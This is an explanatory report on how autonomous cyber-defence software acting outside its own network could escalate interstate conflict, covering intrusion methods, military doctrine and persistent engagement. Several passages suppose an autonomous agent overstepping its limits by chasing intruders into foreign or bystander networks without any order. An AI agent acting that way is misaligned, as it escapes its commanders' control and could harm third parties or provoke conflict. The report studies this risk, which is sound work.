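# Escalation Risks of Autonomous Cyber Defence That Acts Beyond Its Own Network

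## Networks, autonomous agents and escalation: the basic ideas

Autonomous cyber defence uses software to detect intrusions into computer networks and act against them without waiting for a person to direct each step. Most such software works only inside the network it protects, where it might block a connection or isolate an infected machine. Cyber defence can also extend beyond the defender's own network. Since 2018 the United States has had a policy, "defend forward", of disrupting hostile activity at its source, which can mean entering computers that belong to somebody else. Military doctrine calls one's own networks blue, an adversary's red, and all others grey.

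Defensive software that acts on its own outside the network it protects may enter a foreign government's systems without any person having chosen the moment or the machine. That government may take the intrusion for the start of an attack, so a measure meant as defence could start a conflict between states or make an existing one worse. Judging how serious this risk is requires some knowledge of how intrusions work, what "autonomous" means for software, and what strategists mean by escalation.

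### How an intrusion unfolds

An intruder needs a way to reach the target, a weakness to exploit, and an action to carry out once inside. Lin (2012), in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace*, calls these access, vulnerability and payload, and compares them to breaking into a filing cabinet. Access is the path to the cabinet, the vulnerability is an easily picked lock, and the payload is whatever the burglar then does to the papers. A badly secured system may still be safe if nobody can reach it, just as a weak lock is no help to a burglar who cannot get to the cabinet.

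Real intrusions have more steps. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods, lists fifteen goals an intruder may pursue, from reconnaissance to "impact", which covers manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data. The goals that matter most here are getting in, moving from machine to machine (lateral movement), controlling captured machines remotely, and finally stealing data or doing damage.

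Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, issued in February 2024 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners, describes how the group worked. It first studied each victim's network layout, security measures and staff, then got in through flaws in internet-facing equipment such as routers and firewalls. On one victim's unpatched firewall, somebody had left the details of an administrator's account. The intruders used accounts like that to log in to the domain controller, the server that holds every user's credentials, and copied its database, probably to work out the passwords on their own machines. They then used the passwords to move towards the equipment that runs physical plant,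 such as water and energy controls. In one confirmed case they got into a control system and were in a position to move on to another.

The Volt Typhoon hackers kept access to some networks for at least five years, returning from time to time for fresh passwords and showing little interest in other data. The US agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to disrupt American infrastructure in a major crisis or war. Because no disruption had yet happened, they inferred this intention largely from the choice of targets and the absence of ordinary spying.

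An intruder has to communicate with a captured machine to make use of it. Many leave behind an implant, software that stays on the machine and keeps the intruder's access open. (Volt Typhoon did this sparingly and mostly used the administrators' own tools, which attract less notice.) The implant exchanges messages with a command-and-control server, a remote computer that sends instructions and collects the results. MITRE ATT&CK's *Command and Control* entry notes that intruders commonly make this traffic look normal. The server is an obvious target for a defender who wants to do more than clean up, because shutting it down stops the implants from getting instructions, at least for a while.

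### Other people's computers

The server and the path to it may well belong to an innocent third party. Intruders hijack large numbers of poorly secured devices and send their traffic through them. A set of such devices under one remote controller is called a botnet. In *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from nine other countries judged that most Chinese-linked groups now work this way, attracted by the low cost, low risk and deniability. A Chinese company ran one such network, Raptor Train, which had infected more than 200,000 devices worldwide by 2024, including home routers, web cameras, video recorders and storage drives. Volt Typhoon used another, the KV Botnet, which consisted mainly of old Cisco and NetGear routers that no longer received security updates.

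In the usual relay network, an intruder's traffic passes through an entry node, often a rented server, then several hijacked devices, then an exit node, which tends to be in the same part of the world as the target. A factory in Ohio would see a connection from a home router, perhaps also in Ohio. A defender who disabled that router would knock a household off the internet, and the intruder could switch to another router. Tracing the traffic further back would mean entering one stranger's device after another, possibly in several countries.

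This is a large part of the problem of attribution, or establishing which machine, person or state is behind an intrusion. A defender can find the machine easily and still learn almost nothing. Lin is concerned with the hardest version, naming the party that should bear political responsibility. Lin also distinguishes technical attribution, which uses only clues from the operation itself, from all-source attribution, which adds everything else an intelligence service knows. Attribution gets harder if the methods are new, the intruder makes no mistakes, no motive is apparent, or the defender has to respond too fast to investigate. Lin thought all of these rarely coincided and considered the problem less hopeless than people often claimed.

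The Volt Typhoon findings partly support that view. Agencies did name a state, but only after incident-response work at several victims, and after the group had been inside some of them for years. The British advisory adds two complications that are not on Lin's list. Several groups may share one botnet, and some botnets carry the traffic of paying customers who are merely browsing. A defender who correctly identifies the network may therefore still not know who was using it that day. A program that has to respond to an intrusion within seconds will have little evidence beyond the technical clues.

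### Where the perimeter runs

In this report, the perimeter is the boundary of the systems that a defender owns or has authority to protect. It used to be fairly easy to picture as an office, its cables, and a firewall where the cables met the outside world. *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), from the US standards agency NIST, explains why that picture no longer fits. Staff work remotely and use their own phones and laptops, and much of an organisation's data sits in the cloud, on equipment outside any boundary that the organisation owns. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, describes conventional network boundaries as dissolved.

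Suppose an employee logs in from home to a server that the company rents. The company controls the data and software on the server, a cloud provider owns the hardware, and the employee or an internet provider owns the router in between. Ownership suggests that the company's defensive software may not inspect the router, but a contract might allow it. A botnet could also have taken over the router, which would make it both a colleague's equipment and part of the attack. A program cannot tell from an internet address whether the device's owner has agreed to let it in. Software can cross the company's network perimeter by following an ordinary connection, and its operators may find out only afterwards or not at all.

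### What makes software autonomous

*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024) defines an autonomous system as one that pursues its goal within an environment without direct or real-time human control. This builds on the legal scholar Tim McFarland's definition, under which a system is autonomous if it can achieve goals its operator gave it beforehand without needing continuing instructions from outside. Philosophers usually use "autonomy" to mean the freedom to choose one's own goals, but no defensive software has that freedom, and the argument about escalation does not require it.

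On this account, autonomy is a way for people to exercise control in advance, when they write a program or set its goal. Stuxnet, malicious software that was discovered in 2010 and that the United States and Israel reportedly built, is an example. It altered the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz from computers that were not on a network. Nobody could steer it while it ran, so its makers had to decide beforehand what it would look for and what it would do.

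Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees. A program may perform some functions alone and wait for approval for others, or act alone only when its operators are out of reach. It also does not need to use artificial intelligence. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook is a standard introduction to AI, take a narrower view and hold that a system lacks autonomy if it relies on its designer's knowledge without learning from its own experience. Haataja prefers the broader definition because the law is mainly concerned with a system's effects. That definition also suits the study of escalation, because a government that finds foreign software in its networks will react to what the software has done, however it was built. Its drawback is that it groups very different programs together, and Haataja accepts that systems using AI are more likely to have unpredictable effects.

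The simplest programs follow rules that people have written. A firewall checks each piece of incoming traffic against its rules and allows or blocks it, normally without the user noticing. When it makes a mistake, the fault is in the rules, and an engineer can find it by reading them.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by practice. The designer builds a simulated network, lets the program try out actions in it and scores the results, and over many rounds the program comes to favour actions that score well. The Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) is an open competition that uses such simulations. In 2023 CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed the field and found no autonomous defence system in operational use. A real network never quite matches the simulation, and their report treats that mismatch as one of the main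 obstacles. It also defines autonomous defence as limited to the defended network. A designer can enforce this limit fairly directly on a reinforcement-learning agent by leaving actions outside that network off the list of moves the agent can make.

Agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, have emerged quickly since then. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system in which a language model plans, uses software tools, observes what happens and adapts its next step. Given a warning about a suspicious login, such an agent might read the logs, look up the address, decide that the account has been stolen, lock it, and check whether the intruder has come back by another route. The survey also covers cochise, a research system built for attack, which can take over accounts in Active Directory, the Microsoft system whose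 database Volt Typhoon kept copying.

Shahriar and colleagues grade autonomy from level 0, where the system only recommends, to level 3, where it carries out a whole task with little or no human involvement. The levels measure how much authority people have given the system, so the same model can power both a level 1 assistant and a level 3 agent, and the only difference may be whether a human approves each action. Across 274 papers, they found that defensive agents had less autonomy than offensive ones, because the defensive ones often had to wait for approval. A defender under pressure could close that gap by changing a setting. A language-model agent is also harder to confine than a CAGE contestant, because it uses general tools such as a command line, which can often reach other people's servers as well as the defender's own.

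### Escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds depend on perception, so the two sides may not share them. In 1995, NATO planners bombing Bosnian Serb forces used cruise missiles against one air-defence target for purely practical reasons. Serbian leaders, who had not seen cruise missiles used earlier in the campaign, interpreted this as a major escalation.

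Vertical escalation is an increase in intensity through new weapons or new kinds of target. In cyberspace, an attacker might move from copying a ministry's files to wiping them. Horizontal escalation is a spread to new places or parties, as when a state chases an intruder into servers in a neutral country and so gives that country a grievance. The RAND study warns that the two are hard to separate in practice and gives the example of attacks on computer networks, which could be both at once. Because botnets are spread across the world, a defender who pursues an intruder far enough is likely to widen the conflict even if each step is mild.

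The study also separates escalation by how it comes about, which matters more because the remedies differ. Deliberate escalation, in which a state knowingly raises the stakes and hopes to gain from it, is the easiest to recognise. For example, a state that is losing a border dispute might shut down its rival's main port. The rival's best protection is deterrence, which means making such an attack look too harmful to the attacker or too unlikely to work.

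In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but does not realise that it is crossing one of the other side's thresholds. Suppose a defender enters a foreign military server only to watch a hacking group that uses it, but the server also supports the host country's air defences. The host country concludes that someone is preparing a strike. Deterrence cannot prevent this, because the defender does not know it is crossing a threshold. Better knowledge of the other side's thresholds would help, but Lin expects these to be especially hard to communicate in cyberspace, even in peacetime.

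Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody in charge intended. For example, a program meant to disable a command-and-control server might use a wrong address and disable a hospital's system in another country. In the historical precedent, German bombers hit London by mistake on the night of 24 August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, which helped to bring on the Blitz. Careful design, clear orders and training make such accidents rarer but do not eliminate them.

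Lin adds catalytic escalation, in which one party sets two others against each other. For example, an intruder in one country could attack a second country through hijacked machines in a third. The second country then strikes back at the third, which sees the strike as unprovoked. The anonymity of cyber operations makes this easier to arrange than with missiles. Lin is cautious about applying the older escalation theory to cyber operations, because it was developed around nuclear weapons, whose use is hard to mistake for anything else.

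An autonomous agent fits these categories awkwardly. If commanders authorise it to enter foreign networks and misjudge the reaction, the escalation is inadvertent. If it enters them to achieve a goal that its commanders expected it to pursue within its own network, the RAND study's account points to accidental escalation, which includes cases where forces act in ways their leaders did not intend. The other government may be unable to tell which has happened. Its technicians may find an unfamiliar program, a connection to a server abroad and perhaps a copied password file, and have to guess the agent's purpose from these.

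## Blue, grey and red cyberspace, and the missions defined by them

American officers classify cyber operations as defensive or offensive by their stated purpose, which a military command will normally have set out in an order before sending a program into foreign systems. They also label networks blue, grey or red, roughly according to who owns or protects them. Both schemes appear in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018), usually cited as Joint Publication 3-12. This doctrine does not have the force of law, but commanders must follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances call for something else.

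The 2018 edition is the latest that the public can read in full. The Joint Staff issued its successor in December 2022 but restricted it to people with Defense Department access cards, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* (2023). The most detailed public source on the new edition is a textbook for US Army War College students, Hillebrand and Ault's *Strategic Cyberspace Operations Primer* (2023), which gives many of the new edition's definitions with page references. Its editors stress that the book is not approved doctrine, but it is good evidence of the new wording.

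### Three colours and the test for red

Staff officers cannot watch movement in cyberspace as they would watch ships, so the Joint Chiefs give them three labels, blue, grey and red, based on location and ownership. Blue cyberspace covers the areas that the United States and its mission partners protect, and others that the Defense Department may be ordered to protect. The department has standing orders to protect only its own network, which is enormous and includes leased computers, smartphones, industrial control systems and the electronics inside weapons. A power company's network can also be blue, because the department might be ordered to defend it.

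Red cyberspace is the part of cyberspace that an adversary or enemy owns or controls. The Joint Chiefs define control narrowly, as the ability to direct a link or node "to the exclusion of others", so having a presence there is not enough. Intruders can remain undetected in a system that still works normally for its owner, as the Volt Typhoon hackers did in American infrastructure. Without the exclusion requirement, a network would be reclassified every time someone broke into it.

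Grey cyberspace is everything that is neither blue nor red, including a Brazilian hospital's network, a neutral government's tax records and most of the world's home routers. The Joint Chiefs state that there is "no stateless maneuver space" in cyberspace, so grey networks differ from the high seas, where any navy can sail. Every physical component has a public or private owner who can restrict access to it, and planners start from its physical location when they work out which laws apply.

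They do not rule out American operations in foreign cyberspace, but conclude that forces there may have to move clandestinely, without the knowledge of the state where the equipment is located. This means operations in grey space will often take place on the territory of governments that have not consented, some of them neutral or friendly.

Rival forces can also share a network. Planners look for "key terrain", meaning positions that give a marked advantage, such as an access point to a major communications line. On land an army usually holds such a position by keeping others out, but in cyberspace a secure presence may be enough. The Joint Chiefs note that American forces and an adversary could occupy the same position without knowing it. An agent exploring a grey network might therefore come across another state's software unrelated to the intruder it is chasing.

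### Missions and actions

In this doctrine, a mission is the task that an order sets, and an action is what operators do to carry it out. There are formally three missions, but the internal and external forms of defence differ enough to count as separate missions.

Network operations keep the department's own network running and secure it against threats in general. Most defensive missions are internal defensive measures, which deal with a specific threat inside the defended network, for instance by isolating a compromised segment or restoring it to a safe state. A team may begin by searching important systems for a suspected intruder before it has found any trace of a break-in.

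Response actions take place outside the defended network and without the permission of the affected system's owner, normally in foreign cyberspace. The permission test is fairly recent. The definition in the 2013 edition, quoted in *The Art of the Cyber Jab* (Scott, 2018), a monograph by a US Army major, required only that authorised defensive measures take place outside the defended network. Offensive operations, the last of the four missions, project power in and through foreign cyberspace.

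The Joint Chiefs distinguish the four actions by their effects. Security actions, such as patching software or requiring stronger passwords, reduce weaknesses before any particular threat appears. Defence actions detect and remove a threat that has got past those measures or is about to. Exploitation covers everything operators do in grey or red cyberspace short of causing attack effects, including breaking in, keeping access, mapping networks, collecting information and placing tools for later use. Attack actions degrade, disrupt or destroy a function, or manipulate data so that something in the physical world stops working. Victims eventually notice an attack because it takes a function away from them, whereas exploitation often depends on staying hidden.

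In the 2018 edition, missions and actions fit together as follows.

| Mission | Where it takes place | Purpose | Actions | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network operations | Inside the Defense Department's network | Secure the network before any specific threat appears | Security | Standing order |
| Internal defensive measures | Inside the defended network | Defeat a specific threat | Defence | Standing order for the department's network; separate order to defend anyone else's |
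| Response actions | Outside the defended network, without the owner's permission | Defeat an ongoing or imminent threat to blue cyberspace | Exploitation, attack | Separate mission order |
| Offensive operations | Outside blue cyberspace | Any other purpose | Exploitation, attack | Separate mission order |

The last column is especially important for autonomous agents. Internal missions run continuously. The Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command (DCDC), a component of US Cyber Command, directs them across 45 areas of the department's network, where operators can switch from routine security to active defence under existing authority. The Joint Chiefs favour automation for protecting blue cyberspace because, in their view, automated procedures are often more effective against an intruder at first than manual ones. External missions are episodic, and each needs an order that takes account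 of scope, rules of engagement and measurable objectives. The command must also check its plans with other parts of the government, which may already be inside the same target.

Response actions may in some cases amount to a use of force, with physical damage to enemy systems, depending on factors such as whether hostilities are under way, how certain the attribution is and how much harm the threat has done or could do. Scott describes them as defence with "offensive-like effects" and argues that army commanders at corps level and below should have them available, under tight restrictions. Those commanders can already return artillery fire, and Scott sees response actions as the cyber equivalent. The analogy is weakest on attribution, because tracing a shell leads to the gun that fired it, while the last visible machine in an intrusion often belongs to a bystander.

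### One intrusion, two labels

The Joint Chiefs classify a mission as defensive or offensive only by the intent of the authority that orders it. They expressly exclude the actions taken, the forces involved, the type of military authority and the tools. For example, a team might break into a server in Malaysia and copy the list of machines connecting to it. The break-in is a response action if the team's order is to trace an ongoing theft of Pentagon files, but an offensive operation if the order is to prepare to cut the server off in a future war. The server's logs would be identical in both cases, and a single order can serve both purposes.

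The rule makes sense for the command that gives the order, because operators can use the stated purpose to judge when they have finished and what would exceed their task. It is little help to anyone else. The Joint Chiefs recognise this in the case of foreign intruders, and tell American planners not to use the mission terms for an adversary, whose intent may be uncertain, but to say "malicious cyberspace activity" or choose a generic word that fits the effects. A Malaysian analyst looking at an American break-in is in the same position and could reasonably do the same.

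An autonomous agent can also act in a way that fits none of the scheme's missions. For example, a commander might order an agent to defend a network, and the agent might follow an intruder out to a foreign server. The agent would then have carried out an exploitation action that belongs to no mission. Internal defensive measures take place inside the defended network by definition, and a response action needs an order that nobody gave. The commander's defensive intent would not supply the missing authority.

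### Threats that are neither ongoing nor imminent

The Joint Chiefs also treat offensive missions as a residual category. Any mission outside blue cyberspace is offensive unless the commander intends to defend blue cyberspace against an ongoing or imminent cyberspace threat. A protective purpose is therefore not enough to make a mission defensive. If a military command kept an agent inside a foreign telecoms company for years in case hackers misused the company's equipment, the 2018 text would class this as an offensive operation consisting of exploitation, because no attack was under way or about to begin.

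The line is not entirely firm, because the mission definitions set no time limit for "imminent". During Volt Typhoon's years inside American networks the threat was ongoing, so a mission to watch the group's servers could have counted as a response action throughout. Once the victims had removed the group, a commander could still argue that such persistent intruders would soon return, and could repeat the argument the following year.

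The 2022 edition, as Hillebrand and Ault present it, gives commanders somewhat more freedom to act. It describes some response actions as occurring before an imminent threat can act, and counts these as "defending forward". The official who authorises the mission judges whether the threat is urgent enough.

The same edition classifies some clearly protective missions as offensive because the threat they counter does not come through cyberspace. For example, disabling the computers of a missile battery that is about to fire on a ship would be an offensive cyberspace operation. American planners do not use "offensive" to mean "aggressive", though a foreign reader could easily take it that way.

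### The separate track for national intelligence

Much long-term collection has neither label, because an intelligence agency does it. The Defense Department's cyberspace operations include both military and national intelligence operations, but joint doctrine guides only the military ones. National agencies such as the NSA work to national intelligence priorities, although their findings may help a commander plan. Military units also collect intelligence, as part of exploitation, to prepare for future military operations. A foothold in that foreign telecoms company could be a response action, an offensive operation or a national intelligence operation, and the company's engineers would find the same thing in each case.

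The two tracks are closely connected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that the same officer commands Cyber Command and directs the NSA, and that the two organisations share a site at Fort Meade in Maryland. The tracks differ in their legal basis and oversight. A covert action, meaning a secret effort to influence events abroad rather than to collect intelligence, normally requires a written finding by the president and notice to the congressional intelligence committees. Traditional military activities are exempt, and the defence authorisation act for 2019 classed clandestine military operations in cyberspace as such activities. The armed services committees receive quarterly briefings on cyber operations.

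Approval within the executive branch has also become easier to get. According to former officials, a 2012 directive from the Obama administration required several agencies to approve any significant cyber operation. In 2018 the White House replaced it with a classified memorandum, NSPM-13, which reportedly gives the head of Cyber Command more authority. As far as the public record shows, neither document gave standing permission to software.

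### What the 2022 edition changed

The definition of blue cyberspace now rests mainly on nationality. Hillebrand and Ault's version covers whatever the US government or a US person owns or controls, plus other areas the department has orders to protect. An ally's network is blue only while such an order lasts. Red now includes networks owned or controlled on an adversary's behalf, which would bring in front companies and hired hackers. The test of exclusive control is unchanged. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-12, Cyberspace Operations* lists the changes the service made to its own doctrine to match the new edition, including those to the three zones, response actions, offensive operations and the rule for categorising missions.

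There is also a fifth action, system operation, for routine upkeep such as repairs and help desks. A more important addition is that exploitation now counts as "attack-specific preparations" if its only possible purpose is to enable a later attack. Few intrusions will meet that standard, because most access has some conceivable intelligence use. Still, American planners now have an official term for the kind of positioning that US agencies later attributed to Volt Typhoon.

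American teams may hunt for intruders in a foreign government's networks at its invitation. This counts as an internal defensive measure even though the networks are grey or red, so permission can matter more than location in classifying a mission. DefenseScoop quotes a new definition of "expeditionary" operations, which require forces to deploy physically, often because the target is on a closed network that nobody can reach remotely.

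### Five hard cases

The colours can overlap on a rented cloud server. If the Defense Department rents the server, it is blue, because the department's network includes leased systems. If a hostile hacking group rents one from an American company, the hardware is blue under the 2022 definition, assuming that "US person" includes companies, as it usually does in American law. But the group decides what the server does, which suggests it is red. The company can still switch the server off, so the group does not control it to the exclusion of others, and on a strict reading the server is not red.

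The Joint Chiefs describe cyberspace in three layers: physical equipment, the logical network that software builds on top of it, and the accounts that people use. They do not specify which layer the colours describe. One physical computer can host many virtual servers, so a command aimed at the hackers could also affect a dentist's booking system on the same machine. The simplest solution is to ask the hosting company to act. If the company permits the operation, it is no longer a response action.

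An ally's network was plausibly blue in 2018, since the definition mentioned areas that mission partners protect. Under the 2022 wording, it is grey unless the Defense Department has orders to protect it. Neither colour means that the ally has consented to an operation there. If an American team enters a French ministry's system to stop an intruder without French consent, the mission meets the definition of a response action, even if the two governments are friendly. An agent that treated every blue address as open to it could therefore carry out a response action without classifying it as one.

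A pursuing agent would probably encounter hijacked home routers more often than anything else. A hijacked router in a Uruguayan home, for example, is grey because the household owns it and still uses it, so the hijacker has a presence on it but not exclusive control. If the hijacker locked the household out, the router might become red, but the household and the Uruguayan government would have just as much reason to object to an American intrusion.

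The action matters more than the colour. Removing the hijacker's software while leaving the router working would resemble what the Joint Chiefs call an external countermeasure, which typically affects only the malicious activity and ends when the threat stops. Shutting the router down would be an attack action, and either step would need an order. If the router were in Ohio, it would be blue under the 2022 definition because a US person owns it. Military cyber forces working outside the department's network generally have to stay in grey and red space, so the job would normally fall to civilian agencies such as the FBI.

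A machine in one's own network stays blue when an adversary plants an implant on it, because the adversary has only a presence there. Removing the implant is an ordinary defence action under standing orders. Blocking its messages at the perimeter is also internal, and the Joint Chiefs give this kind of blocking as an example of an internal countermeasure. Following the messages back and logging in to the command-and-control server is a response action. Feeding the implant false documents to send back to the adversary is harder to classify, because the defender acts only on its own machine but the effect occurs in red space. The Joint Chiefs define internal measures by where the action occurs, which favours calling this internal, although the adversary may see it as manipulation of its own systems.

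A decoy file that reports back raises the same problem more sharply. The defender plants a tempting document on its own server, a thief copies it, and when the thief opens it, the file sends back the address of the thief's computer. The defender has not broken into anything, but the file has collected information from a system outside the perimeter without the system owner's permission, which fits exploitation. Identifying the source of a threat is also one of the uses that the Joint Chiefs list for external countermeasures.

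Whether a decoy counts as a response action probably depends on what it does. A document that only loads an image from the defender's website behaves like an ordinary web page, while a file that runs code to list the contents of the thief's disk is hard to tell apart from an implant. The decoy also fits awkwardly with the requirement of a specific threat, because the defender plants it before any thief has appeared. An agent that planted such files as routine security could start response actions on computers it had never looked for, in countries that nobody had considered.

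### Canada, Britain and NATO

Canada's Communications Security Establishment Act of 2019 gives the country's signals intelligence agency separate mandates for "defensive" and "active" cyber operations. Defensive operations help protect federal systems and others that the government designates as important. Active operations degrade, disrupt, influence, respond to or interfere with the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign people, states or groups, as they relate to international affairs, defence or security. Both kinds can reach into foreign networks, but neither may target infrastructure in Canada. The defence minister authorises both, but must consult the foreign minister about a defensive operation and needs the foreign minister's request or consent for an active one.

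Like the American scheme, this one sorts operations by purpose, but the Canadian statute does not require an ongoing or imminent threat. Canada could therefore classify a pre-emptive operation as defensive when the Joint Chiefs would call it offensive. Canada is stricter about collecting information, because neither kind of authorisation allows the agency to acquire it during an operation without a separate authorisation.

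British doctrine defines these missions more loosely. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Primer* (2022), in its chapter on *Cyber functions*, defines offensive cyber operations as activities that project power to achieve military objectives in or through cyberspace. It defines defensive operations as active and passive measures to prevent, nullify or reduce the effect of an adversary's actions. Neither definition mentions where the affected system is or whether its owner has given permission, so a British operation against a hacker's server abroad could fit either one. The chapter also divides a cyberattack into seven overlapping phases, beginning with gathering intelligence on the target.

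In Britain, control rests with senior ministers. According to King's College London's *The ethics of offensive cyber*, they authorise interference with equipment under the Intelligence Services Act 1994 and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 if they judge it necessary and proportionate and it has a sound legal basis. Military and intelligence work is also less separate than in the United States. In *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*, the National Cyber Force says it draws staff from both the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and works continually to disrupt threats. A British software agent operating abroad might therefore serve both a military and an intelligence purpose for the same organisation.

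NATO as an organisation has a purely defensive cyber posture. Its counterpart to the American publication, the *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (2020), defines cyberspace operations broadly, as actions meant to preserve friendly freedom of action in cyberspace, to create effects that achieve military objectives, or both. If an allied mission needs offensive effects, individual member states supply them voluntarily, and only for an operation approved by the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body. Each state may attach its own limits, according to the Lieber Institute's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions*. An agent that crossed into foreign networks on NATO's behalf would therefore belong to one member and follow that member's rules, and two allies in the same operation could disagree about whether it was defending or attacking.

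## Operating in contested space: persistent engagement, defend forward and active cyber defence

Doctrine classifies operations outside a state's own networks but does not settle how often the state should carry them out. For years the United States seldom did so and relied largely on threats of punishment. In 2018 Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement, which makes work in foreign networks a daily activity, and the Defense Department adopted the related policy of defend forward. Other governments have since given themselves similar but narrower powers. Japan's took effect in October 2026.

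These policies affect how a government would interpret a stray agent. Where states routinely enter each other's networks, a government may dismiss an intrusion that would be alarming if intrusions were rare, but it also has good reason to assume that a commander ordered it.

### The reasoning behind persistent engagement

Michael Fischerkeller of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, and the political scientist Richard Harknett developed the theory. They later expanded it into a book, *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), with Emily Goldman, a strategist at Cyber Command.

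Theorists of persistent engagement argue that because networks are interconnected, rival states are in constant contact, even outside a crisis. Software also keeps changing, so new weaknesses appear all the time. A defender who has fixed every known flaw may be exposed again within days, and no amount of work produces a lasting defence. The theorists conclude that security depends on taking the initiative, which means finding weaknesses in a state's own systems and its opponent's before the opponent exploits them. If a state waits to respond to an attack, the opponent always chooses the time and place.

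The theory also holds that small losses add up. The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative* argues that the United States could lose relative power without being defeated in an armed conflict. For example, a rival might steal designs from a hundred companies over ten years. No single theft would justify a war, so the threat of war would not prevent any of them.

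Deterrence needs a reasonably clear line and a believable threat, and it succeeds when the rival does not act. Persistent engagement differs mainly in trying to make the rival's operations fail while they are under way, by exposing its tools or cutting off its servers so that it has to spend time rebuilding. Writing in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, Fischerkeller and Harknett keep deterrence for armed conflict and assign persistent engagement to the competition below that level.

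Proponents of persistent engagement call most operations short of an armed attack "agreed competition". Operations with effects equivalent to an armed attack fall outside it. The term adapts an idea of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who observed that enemies in a limited war often respect limits that neither has formally accepted. For example, two states may steal each other's diplomatic cables for decades, yet both treat a blackout in a capital city as something quite different. Each has learned the limit by watching what the other does and does not do, a process that the strategist Thomas Schelling called tacit bargaining.

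The concept is meant to answer the worry that a more active posture would lead to escalation. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, objected that officials and scholars had concentrated on rare attacks that might cause physical damage or deaths. They argued that two states that step up their activity within agreed competition are competing harder, not escalating.

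This answer depends partly on how escalation is defined. Under RAND's definition, a threshold counts if at least one side regards it as significant, and a government may draw its own threshold well below an armed attack. Fischerkeller (2018), in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, described the competition as still maturing and accepted that states might disagree about which operations were acceptable.

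Autonomous agents make the bargaining harder because a state can communicate through its conduct only if the conduct reflects its choices. If an American agent followed an intruder into a foreign finance ministry without orders, the ministry could reasonably conclude that Washington now considers finance ministries fair targets, and might respond by entering the US Treasury's systems. An apology would help only if the ministry believed it, and American officials might be reluctant to admit that they had lost control of the software.

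### Defend forward and hunt forward

Persistent engagement describes how Cyber Command competes over time. Defend forward, a term from the Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy, describes where it competes, which is at the source of malicious activity, including activity below the level of armed conflict. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, for instance, Cyber Command reportedly cut the internet connection of the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that had run fake American accounts on social media. Neither the company nor the Russian government had agreed to this. Under military doctrine, the operation was either a response action or an offensive operation, depending on the purpose stated in the order.

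In a hunt-forward mission, a government invites an American team to search its networks for intruders, and the team shares what it finds with the host. Cyber Command sent teams to Montenegro in 2018 and to Ukraine in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The host gets skilled help, and the Americans get an early look at malware that the same hackers might later use in the United States. The hackers' government may resent losing its access, but it would have to admit to the intrusion to complain.

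An agent on a hunt-forward mission would still have a perimeter, consisting of the systems the host country has opened to the team. If it followed a trail from a Montenegrin ministry to a rented server in Serbia, a single connection would take it outside that perimeter, because Montenegro could not have authorised access to the Serbian server.

### Whether constant contact calms rivals or provokes them

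Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict at Columbia University, set out the main objection to persistent engagement in a 2019 article in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*. Proponents expect negative feedback, in which rivals meet resistance, learn where the limits are and do less. Healey thought this possible but saw a serious chance of positive feedback, in which engagement amplifies the conflict, because America's rivals may believe that they are the ones responding. Iranian officials, for example, might date the conflict from Stuxnet, while American officials might date it from later Iranian attacks. If each side sees its own operations as responses, more engagement leads both to carry out more of them.

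According to an essay on cyber stability in Lawfare, cyber operations have so far let states release tension without fighting, but if crises multiply elsewhere, cyber competition may come under more pressure than it can absorb. The first three decades of constant contact could therefore be a poor guide to the next three. The essay notes that supporters of persistent engagement might reply that the feedback is destabilising because the United States has responded too little, and that repeated interaction would make the limits clearer.

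This reply is hard to test, because if hostile activity rises after an American campaign, Healey can attribute the rise to provocation and a supporter can treat it as a reason for a larger campaign. A better test would be whether rivals start to avoid particular kinds of target after the United States has pushed back against operations on them, as the bargaining argument predicts.

Jim Miller and Neal Pollard, two sympathetic readers also writing in Lawfare, welcomed the emphasis on learning through tacit bargaining but doubted that an agreed competition could be confined to cyberspace. Their doubt seems right, because a government that loses access to a network can answer with arrests, expulsions or trade measures. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) replied to them in *A Response on Persistent Engagement and Agreed Competition*, and have also considered how the concept applies to other military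 domains.

An adversary's traffic often runs through servers in friendly countries, so disrupting it at the source can mean entering an ally's networks. In 2016 Cyber Command deleted Islamic State propaganda from servers in several countries, reportedly including Germany, after American agencies argued about whether they needed the hosts' consent. In 2019 Max Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict, warned that such operations could damage allies' trust, and that adversaries could exploit this by deliberately using allied networks.

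Replying to Smeets on the wider strategy, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019), in *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence ‘Agreed Competition’*, agreed that Washington had become concerned with campaigns that achieve strategic results without war, and argued that the United States can shape the limits of this competition by taking part in it. That is a reasonable reply about rivals, but allies expect to be asked first, and prior agreements with them would do more good than bargaining through conduct. An autonomous agent would need to know which agreements apply to each server.

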